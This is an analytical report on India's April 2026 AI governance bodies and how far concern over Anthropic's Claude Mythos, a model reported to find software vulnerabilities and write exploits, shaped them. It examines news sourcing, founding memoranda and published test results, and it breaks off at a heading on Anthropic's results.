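# Claude Mythos and the risks to finance and energy behind India's April 2026 AI governance push

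## India's AI policy before April 2026 and the arrival of Mythos

In April 2026 the Indian government set up two bodies to guide its AI policy. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, then reported that alarm over Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, was one reason officials wanted tighter oversight. In Communications Today's copy of the story, an unnamed official said such a model could put sectors like "financial services or energy" at risk. The official also pointed to two controversies over explicit AI-generated content on Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, and did not rule out an AI law covering all sectors.

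The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy in India. On 13 April 2026, the government formed the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), a ten-member body that coordinates AI policy across ministries. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, according to the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). The six-member Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises AIGEG and includes experts from universities, the technology industry and digital policy, according to the state broadcaster's report *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (News On AIR, 2026). A drafting committee under MeitY had proposed both bodies in November 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, though it gave AIGEG a slightly different name.

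### The light-touch approach

For most of the period after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, India's stated position was that AI did not need a law of its own. Existing laws would deal with the harms, and voluntary commitments by companies would cover the rest. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, attribute the phrase "light touch approach" to MeitY in particular. They interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and found disagreement within the government. In April 2023, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council wanted "proactive regulatory intervention", and an official who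 had helped to frame AI policy complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

The existing laws mostly cover content, data and fraud. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the main policy document of the period ("the Guidelines"), has annexes that relate these laws to AI. The most important is the Information Technology Act of 2000. It makes it an offence to cheat by impersonation through a computer, which covers many deepfakes, and it shields online platforms from liability for users' posts only on certain conditions. The criminal code of 2023 covers forgery and defamation. A data protection act, also of 2023, governs the use of personal data to train models, and a consumer protection act covers false claims about what an AI product can do.

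The relevant rules for banks and power companies are about cybersecurity, and most of them predate the current generation of AI. A 2016 framework from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and banking regulator, requires banks to have board-approved cybersecurity policies, continuous monitoring and recovery plans. Since 2022 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, has required organisations to report incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days. The 2014 rules on critical information infrastructure require safeguards for the most important systems, including those in energy. These duties apply to the operators of banks and the grid. Nothing in the annexes requires a developer, Indian or foreign, to test a model's hacking ability before release or report the results to the Indian government.

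None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu consulted supported a standalone AI law, though Microsoft had publicly argued for new laws aimed at "highly capable AI foundation models". Most of the activists and academics in their study also thought a comprehensive law was premature. Paul Emmanuel, who runs a company that makes analytics tools for marketers, told the German broadcaster DW that AI was still in its "dial-up internet era" and that this was no time for roadblocks.

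### The advisory of March 2024

MeitY had already departed from its light-touch approach once. On 1 March 2024, ahead of a general election, it sent online platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It told platforms to obtain the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering users any "under-testing" or unreliable AI model, and to label the output of such models as fallible. Platforms also had to ensure that AI on their services did not discriminate or threaten the electoral process, and to attach a permanent identifier to synthetic material that could be used as misinformation. The ministry asked for a compliance report within 15 days.

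The advisory lasted two weeks. Startups said that a permission requirement could put them out of business before they had a product and would favour large firms with compliance departments. It was unclear what counted as under-tested. A junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said on X that the requirement applied only to large platforms, although MeitY had addressed it to "all intermediaries / platforms". Its legal force was also unclear. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the compliance report but still required unreliable models to be labelled.

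Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, saw the retreat as a sign of agility because the government had tried something, heard the objections and changed course. Mohanty and Sahu attributed it to divisions within the administration. One official suggested to them that the advisory came from another agency's influence, not from MeitY itself. This is a single anonymous remark, but it is consistent with the other disagreements they document.

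Two years before Mythos appeared, the Indian government had already asked for something close to a licensing system for AI models. It was worried then about misinformation before an election, not hacking. The government's wish for tighter control in April 2026 is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that Mythos caused it.

### The Guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025, five months before Mythos. Its statement to Parliament, published as Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), gives this date, and the state broadcaster covered the launch that afternoon in News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Some accounts give early November, but the Mint story gives 15 November, and others connect the release with the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting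 that India hosted in February 2026. The February date probably comes from a government explainer, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which describes the document as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026".

A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after MeitY had received more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft. Amlan Mohanty of the Carnegie India paper was a member. The committee took its seven principles from a report on AI in finance that an RBI committee had published in August 2025, and adapted them for every sector:

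- trust as the foundation
- people first, with human oversight and, as far as possible, final human control
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- systems that users and regulators can understand
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The third most defines the policy's approach. The committee wrote that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". It wanted each sector's regulator to govern how AI is used, without regulating the underlying technology. It also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary, which is nearly the opposite of what MeitY had asked for in March 2024.

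The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at this stage, "given the current assessment of risks", but left room for new laws later. Its action plan had three steps without fixed dates. In the short term, the government would set up the new institutions and look for gaps in existing law. In the medium term, it would amend those laws where necessary, for instance to settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Finally, it would introduce new laws to account for "emerging risks and capabilities". Some voluntary measures could also become compulsory as the industry matured. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, repeated the position in the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025, saying that the Guidelines relied on existing laws and that a horizontal law, one that applies across all sectors, was not required at this stage.

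The committee had postponed an AI law without ruling one out, and had named new capabilities as a reason to reconsider. An official who said in April 2026 that a law remained possible was not contradicting written policy. It would be a change, however, if the government moved to the last step of the plan before finishing the first.

The danger to finance and energy was also known before April 2026. Mohanty and Sahu had listed AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in their table of risks in 2024. The Guidelines include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure under national security, and MeitY's committee wanted reports of AI incidents to help protect telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants. But the committee put its effort into other harms. It called for immediate action on deepfakes. Its table of harms and the laws that apply to them covers impersonation, misuse of personal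 data, misleading advertising, copyright, market manipulation and biased hiring, among others, but has no entry for an AI system that breaks into a computer. The table is only illustrative, but it gives a fair idea of which harms the drafters had in mind.

Pressure for a law was also building before Anthropic's announcement. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive AI legislation, according to Khaitan & Co. The government turned towards regulation later, when S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at MeitY, said on 9 July 2026 that it would begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI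 models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

The alarm over Mythos concerns flaws in software, which work much like flaws in a door lock. If a manufacturer has sold a million households a lock that opens when someone lifts the handle while turning the wrong key, that defect is a vulnerability. A method that reliably uses the defect to open the door is an exploit. The defect is a zero-day if the manufacturer does not yet know about it and so has had no days to fix it. Once the manufacturer finds out, it can design a better lock, but each household remains exposed until it fits the new one. Banks and utilities with old systems worry about how fast they can install software repairs for the same reason. Skill at finding defects, in software as in locks, is useful both to those who fix them and to those who want to break in.

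Claude Mythos Preview ("Mythos") is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote many exploits without human guidance. Anthropic decided against a general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others it did not name, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with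 three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

In its announcement, Anthropic named banking systems and power grids among the things that run on flawed software. The Indian official's choice of finance and energy could therefore reflect work by Indian agencies or simply follow the company's examples. None of the eleven named partners was Indian, so as far as the public list showed, no Indian organisation could use the model that Indian officials were weighing. Anthropic reported discussions with US officials about the model's abilities and mentioned no talks with any other government.

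### Main events, November 2025 to April 2026

- 5 November 2025: MeitY releases the Guidelines.
- 19 December 2025: Prasada tells the upper house that India does not need a horizontal AI law at this stage.
- 15 February 2026: A government explainer for the AI Impact Summit lists new rules on AI-generated content among India's AI policies.
- March 2026: A parliamentary committee calls for a comprehensive AI law.
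- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos and Project Glasswing.
- 13 April 2026: The government forms AIGEG.
- 18 April 2026: MeitY makes the membership and role of TPEC public.
- Second half of April 2026: Mint publishes the officials' remarks about Mythos, finance and energy.
- 29 April 2026: Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reports that AIGEG will argue for a single legal framework for AI companies.
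- 29 April 2026: Kaur (2026), in *India Flags AI Safety Concerns in Talks With Anthropic Over 'Mythos' System*, reports that the government is in talks with Anthropic about the model.

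## What unnamed officials told reporters in April 2026

The claim that Mythos helped push India towards tighter AI rules comes from a Mint story that relied on two unnamed people. Mint described them as senior officials familiar with the matter but did not give their ministries or their connection to the new bodies. Communications Today's *India weighs stricter regulatory framework for artificial intelligence* reprints the story with a credit to LiveMint, Mint's website. The reprint has no date, but Mint referred to the government's notification of both bodies on 13 April and to the launch of Mythos "earlier this month", so the story dates from the second half of April. Mint had seen copies of both notifications and emailed questions to the IT ministry, which did not reply before publication.

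### The two officials in Mint's story

The first official said that TPEC's approach to various sectors "could be different" from the light-touch Guidelines, and that India's stance on regulation was "significantly changing" because AI was evolving so fast. The government had never promised to keep its position for good. The official's quoted remarks don't mention Mythos, Grok, banks or power companies. The official's explanation for the change is so general that it could have been offered at almost any time since the launch of ChatGPT.

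The second official gave the specific causes. Mint paraphrased the official as saying that the need for tighter oversight "was felt" after recent developments, including two controversies over explicit AI-generated content on Grok. Mint added that the launch of advanced models such as Mythos "was also a cause of alarm". It then quoted the official directly as saying that the capabilities of a model like Mythos made it clear that critical sectors could be at risk, "such as financial services or energy". The official said the government would keep all options open, including "the eventual possibility of an AI law across sectors".

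"Alarm" is Mint's word. Mint did not put it in quotation marks or say whom the launch had alarmed. The quotation shows only that one senior official thought models of this kind endangered critical sectors and linked that danger to the case for regulation. Mythos also comes second to Grok in Mint's account. Neither sentence explains why the government created AIGEG and TPEC. Mint took the two bodies as given and cited the recent developments as reasons to expect stricter advice from them.

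In the published remarks, the official does not explain how the harm would occur, cite an incident or an assessment by an Indian agency, or distinguish between, for example, a bank's payment system and the controls of a power station. The official may well have had a threat assessment and left it out of a short comment to a reporter. But the published remarks show only that the official was worried, with finance and energy as examples.

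Mint reported both officials as saying that the recommendations of TPEC and AIGEG were "likely to significantly differ" from the Guidelines, but the only direct quotation on the point is the weaker "could be different". The same officials told Mint that neither body had a timeline for its first report, or a set number of reports or issues to work on. The recommendations therefore could not have been settled, and the officials were forecasting, perhaps with good information, what a committee only days old would recommend.

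Mint also got the origin of the Guidelines wrong. It credited them to a committee of the principal scientific adviser, the government's chief adviser on science, as did the first official in a direct quotation. Balaraman Ravindran led the drafting committee, as LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) confirms, and he now sits on TPEC. The first official was therefore predicting that TPEC would move away from the Guidelines even though one of its six members had led their drafting. That could happen, since the Guidelines allowed for new laws as capabilities changed, but Ravindran's membership makes a gradual revision more likely than a sharp break.

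### What the industry figures added

The fullest description of the danger in Mint's story came from a named source, Vinayak Godse, chief executive of the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body with a seat on TPEC. He said many of India's digital systems run on infrastructure that the attack capabilities of new AI models could make vulnerable. He considered Mythos only one such model. He said others, including open-source models that anyone can download, came with workflows for discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities and could have a "catastrophic and cascading impact on critical sectors". A cascading failure spreads from system to system, as when a power cut stops payments.

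Godse's remarks make the second official's worry more credible, because he works on security and was willing to speak on the record. They also make Mythos less important. If downloadable models could already help to attack critical systems, the government had grounds to act before 7 April, whether or not Anthropic announced anything. Godse didn't ask for a law, but he wanted the government to understand the technology more deeply and to plan for current problems, for the next 12 months and for the two to three years ahead.

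Ashish Aggarwal, vice-president of public policy at Nasscom, the main trade association of India's technology companies, focused more on how the government should organise its rules. He saw "broad alignment" that AI could not be governed sector by sector alone. Sector-specific rules would continue to apply, but the government also needed a coherent approach to AI as a whole because the technology cuts across industries. His quoted argument did not depend on Mythos. It differs considerably from the views Mohanty and Sahu heard in 2024, when they found no support for a standalone AI law among the industry representatives they consulted. But Aggarwal did not endorse such a law, and he wanted "structured industry inputs" before the groups made policy.

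### What other newspapers heard in the same week

A second story based on unnamed officials, Aryan's report on a single legal framework for AI companies, gave a different picture. It ran on the news site Rediff on 29 April but had appeared in the newspaper Business Standard about a week earlier. Vision IAS's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* (2026), a digest for people preparing for civil service exams, has the same content under the date 21 April. So does *India Plans Legal Framework for AI Companies and Tech Oversight* (2026), which the stockbroking firm Angel One published at lunchtime that day. Business Standard may therefore have published before Mint.

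According to Aryan, senior officials expected AIGEG to push for one framework covering developers of large language models, small language models and chatbots. It would apply to every company that operates or offers AI tools in India, including foreign ones. It would set boundaries for AI products and provide for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a product under controlled conditions before a full launch. One official said that rules already existed for internet companies but that AI presented "a different set of challenges", and that AI companies had to be accountable and comply with Indian law.

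Much of the rest was about economic policy. AIGEG would direct most of the funding to a few uses of AI that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months, probably in health care, agriculture and education. It would also consult industry about which jobs AI was likely to affect and how to retrain the people in them.

Neither Mythos nor any danger to banks or the power supply appears in the key points at the head of Aryan's story, the official's quoted remarks, or the summaries by Vision IAS and Angel One. The official's case for a legal framework is that rules written for internet companies do not suit AI companies, an argument that does not depend on the existence of a model that can hack.

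The framework would also be poorly suited to the threat that Mint's second official described. Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale anywhere. The danger to an Indian bank would come from an attacker, quite possibly abroad, who had obtained Mythos or an equally capable model. Rules for companies that offer AI tools in India could require them to test their models and guard against misuse, but the rules would not apply to that attacker or to a developer with no business in the country. Security work by banks and power companies, or early access to the model for Indian defenders, would address the problem more directly. Governments do respond to one problem with a remedy designed for another, so the mismatch does not refute Mint's account, but it suggests that much of the framework had other origins.

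Sharma's (2026) Hindustan Times report, *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*, also dated 21 April, quoted an unnamed official who she said worked at MeitY. The official said that dedicated legislation was unnecessary for now because AI in India was still in an early phase driven by innovation, but that the government had not ruled out a law. Infinity Compliance's fuller copy of the report adds the official's statement that AIGEG and TPEC only advise the government, have no statutory authority and cannot make binding recommendations. This copy does not mention Mythos. It traces the two bodies to the Guidelines and to the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy, which came out in January 2026. The government's own announcement, IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, names the same two documents.

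On 21 April, the Indian press thus reported both that the government was planning a legal framework for AI companies and that it saw no need for an AI law. Both reports could be true, because a framework might consist of amendments to existing acts or new rules under them. The officials may also have disagreed with each other, as officials had over AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

The MeitY official's answer was close to what unnamed officials had told Hindustan Times in November 2025, when MeitY released the Guidelines. Mint's second official, who spoke of an "eventual possibility", said much the same about the law itself. The officials' reasons and tone were new in April.

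### How the claim changed in retelling

Other sites soon rewrote Mint's story and made the link between Mythos and the policy firmer. The Mainstream's *India moves towards stronger AI regulations as risks across sectors grow* keeps the two officials' quotations but adds, without attribution, that concerns about Grok and Mythos "have accelerated the policy rethink". Mint had reported only that the need for tighter oversight was felt after such developments, and it had attributed the point about Grok to the second official. The Mainstream's version presents that official's view as fact. It also omits the lack of a timetable and the ministry's failure to reply, the two details in Mint's story most likely to make a reader cautious.

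StartupTalky's *India Govt Considers Stricter AI Governance Framework as Risks Grow* named Mythos first and Grok second, the reverse of Mint's order, in its section on why the government is pushing for a framework. It said both had heightened worries about dangers to "banking, electricity, and digital infrastructure", though digital infrastructure was not among the official's examples. StartupTalky also merged two separate complaints, one about indecent content and the other about hacking, so its sentence implies that Grok's explicit images endanger the electricity supply, which nobody had suggested.

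The same article uses "framework" for both the expected rules and the new institutions. It describes the framework in one place as "chaired by Ashwini Vaishnaw", which can only mean AIGEG. A reader who then sees that Mythos explains the push for a framework can easily conclude that it explains the creation of AIGEG and TPEC. Mint had not reported that, and StartupTalky does not quite assert it. Its article notes elsewhere that AIGEG carries out recommendations from the Guidelines and the Economic Survey. The mistaken version comes from loose wording and paragraph order, and no new source supports it.

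Business Standard's story changed in a similar way. It reported that officials expected AIGEG to push for a legal framework, but EnterpriseAM's *India draws up a unified AI regulatory framework* says AIGEG had already "proposed" one. The Mainstream's *Govt moves toward legal framework for regulating AI companies and tech oversight* reports officials as saying that concern about emerging AI capabilities had made coordinated governance more urgent. Communications Today's *One rulebook for AI* reports that they contrasted older internet services with AI systems that can increasingly "breach legacy digital defences". Officials may have told Business Standard something like this, which would be a second sign that they were thinking about AI's hacking ability. But neither The Mainstream nor Communications Today quotes an official on the point or names a model, and the summaries by Vision IAS and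 Angel One contain nothing similar.

Avirup Bose, a professor of competition law and policy, later offered a different motive from the danger to banks and energy that Mint's official had described. He suggested that the Mythos affair had "possibly" made India realise that it was not at the regulatory table, and that this had prompted more active policymaking. Both concerns could have been present, but they lead to different policies. A government that feels excluded from decisions about a powerful foreign model will seek access and a say in how developers release such models, while one that fears attacks will want stronger defences at home. Bose was interpreting events from outside, and people who repeat his point can easily drop the "possibly".

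### How much the unnamed officials can establish

Officials will often discuss unsettled policy only if they are not named, and some of what they disclose is accurate. Mint's story is reasonable evidence that in April 2026 at least one senior person in the Indian government regarded Mythos as a threat to critical sectors and as an argument for regulation. It is much weaker evidence of what the government as a whole thought. The second official may have been passing on a shared assessment or arguing for one side in an internal dispute. Officials also use anonymous briefings to test reactions to a law, and a foreign hacking model is a more persuasive public argument for new powers than a recommendation from an economic survey. Nothing in the story shows that this official was testing reactions, but readers cannot rule it out without knowing who was speaking.

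The stories provide less support than their number suggests, because Mint, Business Standard and Hindustan Times may have spoken to some of the same people, and the rewritten versions add no new sources. Of the unnamed officials the three papers quoted, only Mint's second official names Mythos.

The government's motive is harder to establish than the officials' opinions. Even a candid official knows mainly what he or she thought and heard, and the decision to set up AIGEG involved several ministries and followed a recommendation made five months earlier. Drafts from before and after 7 April, or minutes recording why the government acted when it did, could show whether Mythos changed that decision, but the newspapers had neither. Mint had the two notifications, but it used them for dates and membership and quoted nothing from them about Mythos.

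By the end of April, the claim that officials were worried no longer depended on an anonymous source. On 28 April S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary who chairs TPEC, told a conference in Chennai that AI posed a "very real threat" to cybersecurity and that the release of Mythos had made this clear, according to Ease My Prep's *Govt in Talks with Anthropic Over AI Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). The next day Kaur reported that the government had asked Anthropic to explain how the model worked and what safeguards it had. Krishnan was quoted on the threat, but not on why the government had set up the two bodies.

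## What the founding documents of the two bodies show

MeitY created AIGEG and TPEC through two office memoranda, the short administrative notices that Indian ministries use to set up committees. Both are dated 13 April 2026, and the ministry published the first on 16 April and the second on 18 April. Neither mentions Mythos, Anthropic, finance, energy or cybersecurity. They also don't mention social media or explicit AI-generated content, the other worry that Mint's second official raised.

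This is weak evidence by itself, because officials use an office memorandum to set out who sits on a committee and what it has to do, and seldom to explain their motives. The press statement of 16 April, reprinted in The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, does give reasons. The government wrote that AIGEG "gives formal effect to institutional recommendations" in the Guidelines and the Economic Survey. The subheading lists the group's purposes as coordinating policy, promoting responsible innovation and dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. Anthropic had announced Mythos nine days earlier, so mentioning it would have been topical and would have made the government look alert. But ministries also like to present their decisions as the orderly completion of a plan, and the official reasons may not be the only ones.

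### Members and tasks

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) gives the group ten members and nine tasks. Vaishnaw, its chair, is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, as the news agency PTI noted in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Prasada is vice-chair. The other members are:

- the principal scientific adviser
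- the chief economic adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the most senior civil servants in the departments of telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, the staff of the government's main advisory body on national security
- Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, who convenes the group

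MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) gives the committee six members and six tasks. Krishnan chairs the committee and also convenes the group it advises. The two academics are Ravindran and Rajat Moona, the director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. The other three members represent Nasscom, DSCI and the hardware manufacturers' association MAIT.

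AIGEG can coordinate, oversee, study and issue guidelines, but nothing in its memorandum allows it to order a bank or power company to repair its software.

The two bodies could still take up a model like Mythos. TPEC has to "provide inputs on new and emerging capabilities of AI" and identify risks and gaps in regulation. AIGEG has to study "the emerging risks of AI, regulatory gaps, and need for legal amendments". If the DSCI representative believed that a new model could break into software that Indian banks use, they could raise this in TPEC as a new capability, and TPEC could brief AIGEG on the danger and any gap in the law. AIGEG could then issue guidelines or recommend an amendment, which a ministry would have to draft and Parliament would have to pass. TPEC also advises on India's diplomacy on AI governance, so it could discuss how India might gain access to a model that a US company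 controls.

### Where the wording came from

Most of these tasks come from the Guidelines of November 2025, in which MeitY's drafting committee proposed an AI Governance Group and a TPEC to support it, and listed functions for both. In January 2026 the government's economists proposed an AI Economic Council in the Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*. They wanted it to be "separate from the Governance Council" and a "coordinating authority" that would match the spread of AI to India's education system, workforce and resources. MeitY combined the two proposals in one body, which probably explains the "Economic" in AIGEG's name.

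| Task in the April 2026 memoranda | Earlier proposal | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AIGEG: coordinate policy across ministries and regulators | Guidelines | Nothing |
| AIGEG: issue guidelines to hold firms to Indian law | Guidelines | Nothing |
| AIGEG: oversee national initiatives on AI governance | Guidelines | Nothing |
| AIGEG: promote responsible innovation and useful deployment | Guidelines | Nothing |
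| AIGEG: study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments | Guidelines | Nothing |
| AIGEG: develop India's position and strategy on AI governance | Guidelines | Moved from the group's general description to its list of tasks |
| AIGEG: draw up a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment, with its effects on jobs | Economic Survey | "Displacement" of jobs became "impacts" |
| AIGEG: sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" | Economic Survey | "Deploy now" became "deploy" |
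| AIGEG: assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them | Economic Survey | A reference to limited safety nets disappeared |
| TPEC: provide expertise and brief the group | Guidelines | Split into two tasks |
| TPEC: provide inputs on new and emerging capabilities | Guidelines | A briefing topic became a separate task |
| TPEC: identify risks and regulatory gaps | Guidelines | A briefing topic became a separate task |
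| TPEC: follow global developments and advise on diplomacy | Guidelines | Two briefing topics became separate tasks |

The phrase about new and emerging capabilities is thus five months older than the announcement of Mythos, though it might look like a response to the model. MeitY copied the earlier text so closely that its memorandum still refers to TPEC advising the "AI Governance Group", the old name of a body that exists only under its new name. The two memoranda also share a file number that includes the year 2023. Indian ministries normally number a file by the year they open it, so officials probably issued the memoranda from a file that was already about three years old, but the number does not show when they wrote these drafts.

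### Jobs or security

All three tasks that MeitY added to the Guidelines' proposal for AIGEG concern jobs and the economy. The economists had argued that India has abundant labour and that unchecked automation could destabilise the country. They wanted the council to work with companies on a roadmap showing which jobs AI would affect, where the losses would fall, and how much work AI would replace or assist. MeitY adopted this plan with small changes in wording.

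The system for sorting uses of AI also has little to do with hacking. AIGEG is to judge whether a use is ready by looking at data, skills, the legal framework and the labour market's capacity to adjust. MeitY did not include security among these criteria, so a bank's new AI tool could meet all of them and still be easy to break into. AIGEG would also be classifying Indian organisations' uses of AI, not an attacker's.

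The same chapter of the Economic Survey contained language on security that MeitY could have used. The economists called for regular testing and red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to break or misuse a system, and wanted the results made public. They also suggested that India evaluate high-risk models jointly with Britain or the United States. None of this went into the memoranda. MeitY may have omitted it because the economists had assigned the work to India's own AI Safety Institute, a separate body. But if MeitY was rewriting AIGEG's tasks because of a dangerous new model, it could have borrowed from this part of the chapter as easily as from the part about jobs. The economists also described how someone without scientific training might use AI and cheap gene-editing kits to make a pathogen, and they worried that the electricity demand of data centres could make the grid unstable.

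The drafting committee had suggested that TPEC help turn reports of AI incidents into risk frameworks for energy grids and other critical infrastructure, which was the clearest link between TPEC and the energy sector. MeitY also left this work out of TPEC's six tasks, although the general task of identifying risks could cover it.

The changes in AIGEG's membership are more mixed. The drafting committee had wanted the principal scientific adviser to chair the group, but MeitY gave the chair to its own minister. MeitY also added the chief economic adviser and the secretary for economic affairs, and dropped the foreign ministry. The chief economic adviser's office prepares the Economic Survey, so adding the adviser follows naturally from combining the two proposals. On security, MeitY added the representative of the National Security Council Secretariat but dropped the home ministry, which the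 committee had listed among the agencies for cybersecurity analysis and for tracing who is behind an attack.

The Secretariat's seat is the best sign in either memorandum that MeitY wanted more advice on security than the Guidelines had proposed. MeitY may have added the seat in response to Mythos, but it could equally have done so in December or February, since it published no drafts and the committee had described its list of members as illustrative. The committee had recommended that TPEC include experts in several fields, including national security and law enforcement. MeitY appointed nobody as an expert in either of those two fields, though DSCI works on cybersecurity.

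### The missing regulators

Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the software company Persistent Systems, criticised the membership in a late April column for IAPP. She called the absence of sector regulators a "notable gap" and wrote that it had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. She named the RBI, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the telecoms and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board. The drafting committee had suggested all five as members of the group, but MeitY gave none of them a seat on either body.

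The government does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. The closest it has come is IndiaAI's page on AIGEG, which describes the group as aligning policy across sectors while regulators keep their "domain-specific roles". There is a reasonable case for this division of work. The drafting committee had asked for a small decision-making body but then suggested fourteen institutions for it, with room for more. Regulators keep their powers whether or not they have a seat, and the RBI was setting security rules for banks long before AIGEG existed. But AIGEG's first task is to coordinate policy across these regulators, and they have no vote in the group.

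Finance is still much better represented than energy. The Guidelines made the Finance Ministry and the RBI responsible for AI governance in the financial sector, and the ministry has two people in the group, the chief economic adviser and the secretary for economic affairs. But both work mainly on economic policy, and the ministry's Department of Financial Services, which deals with banks, has no seat.

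Neither body has a member representing the power ministry, an electricity regulator or a grid operator, and the drafting committee had not suggested any for the group. AIGEG would have to rely on outsiders or on members with general responsibilities, such as the security representative, for knowledge of the grid. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary of MeitY's Guidelines identifies the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre as the lead body for protecting the country's most important computer systems. The centre has no seat of its own. CERT-In doesn't have one either, but it is part of MeitY, so Krishnan can speak for it.

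MeitY dropped the RBI from the suggested list of AIGEG members and added no one from the power sector. It would probably have included both if fear for banks and the power supply had decided the membership, so this fear is unlikely to have shaped the group. The membership is weaker evidence about whether officials were afraid, because they could have expected regulators to handle urgent security work while AIGEG dealt with general policy.

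A retired senior civil servant makes a broader complaint in ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026). The writer objects that the defence and education ministries are absent and that industry and academia have no permanent seats, only representation on the advisory committee. The main argument is that AIGEG cannot force a reluctant ministry to act: "Coordination without coercive authority produces reports, not results." The writer proposes a council under the prime minister, with AIGEG as its implementing arm. The case is based mostly on jobs, schools and defence, and not at all on Mythos. But the same lack of authority matters for cyberattacks, since AIGEG could agree that a new model endangered the grid and still have to persuade another ministry to act.

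### What the dates can establish

Mythos could have led the government to create the two bodies, to create them sooner, or to change what they worked on. The documents are strong evidence against the first possibility. The drafting committee proposed both bodies five months before Anthropic announced the model, and the government's February summary still listed setting them up as a short-term step. By 7 April the government had also published the ideas behind all nine of AIGEG's tasks and all six of TPEC's. Even without Mythos, India would have had a plan for two such bodies with much the same work.

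The second possibility is harder to test. The announcement came on a Tuesday and MeitY issued the memoranda the following Monday, with three full working days in between. That is very little time to design an inter-ministerial group, combine two proposals and settle on ten members, but enough to finish a draft that is nearly ready. According to their closing lines, the memoranda needed the IT minister's approval, and neither refers to a Cabinet decision, so a minister who was alarmed on 8 April could have had them issued by 13 April.

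But the documents would look the same if Vaishnaw had always planned to approve them that week. The outdated name in TPEC's memorandum might reflect haste or just careless copying. The Guidelines set no dates for their short-term steps, so nobody can call the memoranda early or late. Other events could have prompted MeitY to act in April. The Economic Survey had given it a second proposal to consider in January, India had hosted the AI Impact Summit in February, and a parliamentary committee had called for an AI law in March. The six-day gap makes a connection plausible, but with so many other possible prompts, it isn't enough to make one likely.

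The third possibility, an effect on the agenda, fits the documents best. The tasks on new capabilities and emerging risks are broad enough to cover Mythos. MeitY's statement on TPEC, reported by News On AIR, also described an "adaptive" arrangement in which the committee would turn technical questions into advice the group could use. However, the memoranda do not require either body to examine any particular model, and AIGEG also has three tasks on jobs and deployment to spend its time on. The agenda that officials described to Aryan in April included consultations on which jobs AI would affect, which is almost exactly what the roadmap task requires. Mint's second official could have been right that Mythos would lead the two bodies to recommend stricter rules, but the memoranda would also allow them to spend their first year on employment.

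## What tests of Mythos measured

Two sets of test results were already public when the second official cited by Mint said that a model like Mythos could put financial services or energy at risk. Anthropic had released its own on 7 April, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, had released others by 14 April. Both showed that Mythos was unusually good at breaking into computers, but neither included a test on a bank or a power grid. The closest thing to an energy test was a simulation of industrial equipment, in which Mythos failed.

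### Anthropic's results of 7 April

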